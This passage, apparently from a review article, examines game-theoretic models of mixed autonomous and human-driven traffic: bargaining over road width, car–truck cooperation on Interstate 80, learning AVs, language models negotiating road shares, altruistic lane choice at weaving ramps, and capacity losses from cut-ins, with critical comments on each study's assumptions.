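A less extreme option is for an AV to keep its speed more often when it has right of way. This requires no memory of individual drivers and immediately reduces the benefit of pushing in. In the replicator example, if recognisable AVs refused to yield in 40% of encounters, the share of drivers who push in would fall from 95% to 50% in about 18 months. But at the start of that period, 38% of encounters would end in a conflict, with hard braking or swerving. If AVs had refused equally often from the beginning, when only 5% of drivers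 pushed in, 2% of encounters would have ended in a conflict.

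## Cooperation between whole streams of traffic

A driver who pushes in front of an AV also delays the traffic behind it. A model of every such encounter on a busy motorway would be enormous, so some researchers treat all the AVs on a stretch of road as one player and all the human-driven vehicles as another. Cooperation then means a traffic pattern that benefits both classes, regardless of which individual vehicles give way.

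### Bidding for road width

In *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2022) built a game in which AVs and HDVs bargain over the width of the road. Each class wants to travel as fast as possible and bids for a share of the width, from 0 to 1. If the bids add up to 1 or less, each class keeps to its own share and the traffic forms two separate streams. If they add up to more than 1, the classes mix and all vehicles travel at the same speed, u*.

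A class travels faster when it has more room. Let ρᵢ be the density of class i, in vehicles per kilometre of lane, averaged over the whole road. If the class uses only a share pᵢ of the road, its density there is ρᵢ/pᵢ, so 20 vehicles per kilometre become 40 when they use half the road. The function uᵢ gives the speed of the class at that density.

No class would accept a share that made it slower than mixed traffic. Its minimum road share is the one at which it would travel at exactly the mixed speed:

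pᵢ* = ρᵢ / uᵢ⁻¹(u*),

where uᵢ⁻¹(u*) is the density at which class i travels at u* on its own. The road left over after both minimum shares is the cooperation surplus:

s = 1 − p₁* − p₂*.

The two classes divide s according to a split factor λ between 0 and 1. Class 1 gets p₁* + λs and class 2 gets p₂* + (1 − λ)s.

Suppose the HDVs need at least 0.5 of the road and the AVs at least 0.3. The surplus is 0.2, and an equal split gives the HDVs 0.6 and the AVs 0.4. Suppose also that mixed traffic moves at 15 m/s and that, for simplicity, the speed of each class is proportional to its share.

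| HDVs' bid | AVs' bid | Traffic | HDVs' speed | AVs' speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | separate | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | separate | 21 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | mixed | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | separate | 13.5 m/s | 27.5 m/s |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | mixed | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |

### Why selfish classes may share, or stay mixed

With bids of 0.6 and 0.4, neither class can gain by changing only its own bid. If the HDVs ask for more, the streams mix and their speed falls from 18 m/s to 15. If they ask for less, they crowd themselves into a narrower strip. The same applies to the AVs, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also Pareto efficient, meaning neither class can go faster without slowing the other. This works even if each class cares only about its own speed, because asking for more would mix the streams and slow both classes.

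Bids of 0.75 by the HDVs and 0.55 by the AVs are also an equilibrium, although both classes are slower. To separate the streams on their own, the HDVs would have to cut their bid to 0.45, or the AVs theirs to 0.25, and each of these is below that class's minimum. The game therefore resembles a Stag Hunt. If the minimum shares add up to more than 1, there is no surplus, and mixing is the only equilibrium.

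The surplus depends on how much road each vehicle takes up behind each type of leader. Let dᵢⱼ be the length of road that a vehicle of class i takes up behind one of class j at speed u*. Rearranging the model's equations gives

s = ρ₁ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂) × (d₁₂ + d₂₁ − d₁₁ − d₂₂).

Separating the classes thus saves space only if an HDV following an AV and an AV following an HDV together take up more road than a pair of HDVs and a pair of AVs. Suppose HDVs keep a headway of 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, while AVs keep 1.25 seconds behind HDVs and 1 second behind other AVs. If half the vehicles are AVs and distances are proportional to speed, the surplus is about 5% of the road, much less than the 20% in the example.

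Individual drivers can still break an equilibrium between classes. With an equal split of the surplus, the AVs travel at 20 m/s and the HDVs at 18 m/s, so a human driver would gain by moving into the AVs' stream. If enough drivers did this, the streams would mix again. Shares of 0.625 and 0.375 would remove this incentive, because both streams would then travel at 18.75 m/s.

Li and colleagues also propose a speed policy that guarantees Pareto-efficient equilibria at every traffic density. In another of their examples, a lane policy has counterintuitive effects even though all the players are rational.

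### Cars and trucks on Interstate 80

In *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) later looked for this kind of cooperation in the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. Their two classes were human-driven cars and human-driven trucks, so the test contains no AVs.

They began with 1,907 pairs of vehicles in which one followed the other for at least a minute: 1,830 cars behind cars, 35 cars behind trucks, 39 trucks behind cars and only 3 trucks behind trucks. From these pairs they estimated how speed depends on density for each combination. They then took a snapshot of the traffic every half second, counted the cars and trucks, and calculated the mixed speed, the minimum shares and the surplus.

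To infer the regime in each snapshot, they compared the average speed of each class with the calculated mixed speed. They classified the snapshot as separate streams if both classes were at least that fast and one was faster, even if cars and trucks shared lanes. They classified it as mixed if both travelled at the mixed speed, and as neither in all other cases. A class's road share here measures how efficiently it uses the road and need not correspond to a number of lanes.

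By this definition, cars and trucks cooperated in 13.83% of snapshots. The surplus averaged 0.15 in those snapshots and 0.11 in mixed ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that saving 15% of the road's width would add 330 vehicles an hour to a lane that can carry 2,200. Cars received 81% of the surplus and trucks 19%, although trucks made up only about 4% of the traffic, counting each as 1.5 cars. Dividing each class's share of the surplus by its share of the traffic gives 0.84 for cars and 4.82 for trucks, where 1 would be a proportional split. Chen and colleagues suggest that trucks do well because their size and weight let them occupy space more aggressively.

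Although there are only three truck-truck pairs, they determine the speed function for all trucks, and therefore the trucks' minimum share and their part of the surplus. They are also the basis for the estimate that trucks follow cars at about 38% of the distance they keep from other trucks.

The size of the surplus is also hard to reconcile with the published estimates. At the same speed, cars left about 2.2 times as much road behind trucks as behind other cars. With these estimates, the formula above limits the surplus to about 1.2 times the trucks' share of all vehicles. The filtered data contain 39 trucks and 1,401 cars, which would allow a surplus of about 3%. An average surplus of 15% would require trucks to make up about 15% of the vehicles in a typical snapshot. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

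Speeds that suggest cooperation could also arise by chance. If the calculated mixed speed were right on average but too high or too low at random for each class, both classes would exceed it in about a quarter of snapshots, more than the 13.83% observed. Real errors would probably not be independent, so a quarter is only a rough comparison, but it shows that the observed rate does not establish cooperation.

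Drivers changed lanes most often in the cooperative snapshots. Chen and colleagues think these lane changes may have helped drivers use the road's width better. But these snapshots also tended to have lighter traffic, which makes it easier to change lanes and to drive faster.

### AVs that learn, and language models that bargain

Bids for road width are an abstraction, since no driver bids on behalf of all the others. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, tested whether AVs that only choose lanes could produce a similar result. They trained simulated AVs on a three-lane ring road one kilometre long. Each AV's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. AVs made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic, at four densities below full congestion. A standard traffic simulator controlled the HDVs.

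In all 12 scenarios, HDVs averaged at least 99% of their speed under ordinary lane-changing rules for everyone, and AVs at least 96%. Chen and colleagues treat these results as approximately Pareto efficient, although this allows one class to end up slightly slower than before. Matching the old speeds also does not rule out a better outcome. It seems safer to conclude that AVs can pursue their own speed without slowing HDVs much, at least in this simulation.

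The split that best matched the simulated speeds gave HDVs about 65% of the surplus. Chen and colleagues suggest that AVs may receive a smaller share because their passengers already benefit from automation, for instance through less stressful journeys. This cannot explain the simulated result, because the AVs' reward included only speed and lane changes.

*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B language model bargained directly, one for AVs and one for HDVs. They had five rounds to make compatible bids. They agreed in 32% of trials when both were told to be aggressive, and in 99% when both were told to be fair. However, in more than a quarter of the trials where both were told to be fair, the result left too much of the road unused to count as efficient.

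The order of the results is plausible, but the bargaining differs from the original game. If the models failed to agree, each class received a share in proportion to its density, discounted for the delay, instead of travelling at a mixed speed that would slow everyone. Negotiating aggressively was therefore less risky than in the original game. Zhou and colleagues also point out that modelling populations leaves out interactions between individual vehicles.

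### AVs that stay in the slower lane

AVs can also give up some of their own speed to reduce everyone's delay. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a weaving ramp, a stretch of motorway where entering and exiting vehicles cross paths. Vehicles driving straight through in the outer lane can stay there or move to the inner lane to avoid the entering and exiting traffic. Moving helps the driver but delays vehicles in the inner lane.

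Human drivers choose the lane with less delay for themselves until neither lane is better, a state known as a Wardrop equilibrium. More of them change lanes than would minimise total delay. To minimise it, a central controller assigns the AVs to lanes, and the human drivers then choose their own lanes in response.

Suppose 100 such vehicles approach the ramp. If all the drivers are selfish, 60 stay and 40 move, but total delay would be lowest if 70 stayed. Now suppose some of the vehicles are AVs.

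| AVs | AVs that stay | HDVs that stay | Total that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Up to 60 AVs, each AV that stays in the outer lane allows one human driver to leave it, so nothing changes overall. Beyond that, no human drivers remain in the outer lane to offset the AVs' choice. In a numerical example by Wang and colleagues, total delay likewise begins to fall when AVs make up about 60% of the through vehicles in the outer lane, and is lowest at about 70%.

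In Wang and colleagues' model, human drivers gain nothing from the AVs below the first threshold, because both lanes still have the same delay as before. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that human drivers exploit the AVs in this range. Human drivers begin to gain once AVs pass 60%, because the inner lane becomes faster than the outer one.

In a rough calculation with the paper's cost functions, raising the share that stays from 60% to 70% increases delay for the AVs in the outer lane by about a tenth and reduces delay for the human drivers who move over by nearly a fifth. Total delay, which also includes the entering and exiting vehicles, falls by less than 2%, a small improvement for controlling 70% of the vehicles that have a choice. Above 70%, the added delay per AV shrinks because some AVs can then use the faster lane.

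Differences in drivers' preferences raise the share of AVs needed to reduce total delay. In one simulation, total delay began to fall at about 65% AVs when all AVs had the same preferences and all HDVs were selfish. When both groups contained drivers with different social value orientations, it began to fall only at about 75%. Total delay then falls in steps, because on each plateau one type of driver offsets any change made by the others. AVs that are only partly altruistic may never reduce total delay to its minimum.

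Wang and colleagues fitted their cost functions to simulated traffic and closely predicted lane choices in separate simulations. But the functions assume smooth flow and do not represent queues, so the results may not hold when a weaving ramp is congested, which is when altruistic lane choices would matter most.

### From a cut-in to a loss of capacity

Human drivers can also offset the benefits of AVs by cutting in front of them. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) starts with a Stackelberg game between two vehicles. The human driver who wants to cut in moves first, and assumes that an AV will always brake but that another human driver never will. In simulations, this driver accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an AV but needs 23 metres in front of an HDV. Song calls the range between these two gaps the "exploitation window".

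To carry this game into a model of traffic flow, Song treats each cut-in as if it added vehicles to the road. If the actual density is ρ, traffic moves at the speed it would normally have at density (1 + ε)ρ. The extra term, ε, grows with the number of lane changes and with how long each one disturbs the traffic. The part that comes from cut-ins in front of AVs is proportional to

m(1 − m) × share of gaps in the window × duration of the disturbance,

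where m is the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are automated. With few AVs there are few targets, and with few HDVs there are few drivers to cut in. The product m(1 − m) is largest when half the vehicles are automated.

In Song's simulations, capacity falls from about 1,400 vehicles an hour with no AVs to 1,300 with 50% AVs, a loss of 7%. Capacity is lowest when about 45% of vehicles are AVs, and exceeds its level without AVs only when their share is above 85%. In light traffic with 50% AVs, density in the weaving section rises by 18%. Since the same number of vehicles pass through, their speed must fall by about 15%, although part of this drop comes from ordinary lane changes.

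The capacity loss depends on how long a cut-in disturbs the traffic, which Song assumes is 20 seconds. The loss is about 1% if the disturbance lasts 5 seconds and about 9% if it lasts 25 seconds.

The simulations also depend on two choices that make AVs look worse. They use a window of 10 to 30 metres instead of the 12 to 23 metres derived from the game, and they leave out cut-ins between human drivers, which Song's more general formula includes. At 25 vehicles per kilometre, about 29% of gaps in the model are between 12 and 30 metres, and about 9% are between 23 and 30. If human drivers cut into gaps in the first range in front of AVs and the second in front of each other, the measure of cut-ins is 9.4% with no AVs and 9.5% with 50% AVs. On these assumptions, the total hardly changes at 50% because AVs attract more cut-ins but also replace many of the drivers who would have made them. The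 measure peaks at about 25% AVs, where it is 13% higher than with none.

The behavioural assumptions are also extreme. Human drivers sometimes make room for each other, and the recorded cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars were only about two metres shorter than those in front of HDVs. Song has not yet tested the model on real traffic and plans to fit the drivers' payoffs to recorded cut-ins. Until then, the idea that capacity may dip before it improves is more useful than the 7% figure.

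### What the averages leave out

A stream's average speed is weak evidence of how its drivers treat each other. On Interstate 80, cars and trucks could both be faster than the mixed speed whether drivers opened gaps early, forced their way in or never met. Chen and colleagues also left out the two lanes nearest the ramps, because drivers there often change lanes to enter or leave the highway rather than to gain speed. That was reasonable for a game about speed, but it removed most of the merges from the data.

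An outcome that is efficient for both streams may even make merging harder. Suppose the AVs separate from the HDVs and occupy the lane beside a ramp at 20 m/s, with their front bumpers one second apart. If each car is 5 metres long, the gaps are 15 metres. A driver who merges into the middle of a gap has 5 metres in front and 5 metres behind, so an AV would have to make room. The bargaining game does not include this driver, who belongs to one of the two classes but is not yet on the road they have divided.

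The payoffs in the bargaining game contain only speed, and those in the weaving model measure delay, so neither includes safety. Song's two-vehicle game penalises dangerous gaps, but the flow model keeps only the number of cut-ins and how long they disturb traffic. If two cut-ins happen in the window, one that makes an AV slow slightly counts the same as one that makes it brake as hard as it can. A policy that raises capacity in such a model could therefore still cause more near misses.

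Averages also don't show who loses time. If 1,400 vehicles an hour arrive at a bottleneck that can carry 1,300, the queue reaches 100 vehicles after an hour. A driver who arrives at the start does not wait, but one who joins the end of that queue waits more than four and a half minutes. The drivers whose cut-ins reduced the capacity may be far ahead by then. At the weaving ramp, the delay falls instead on AV passengers, who have to take a slower lane at every such ramp so that others can use the faster one.
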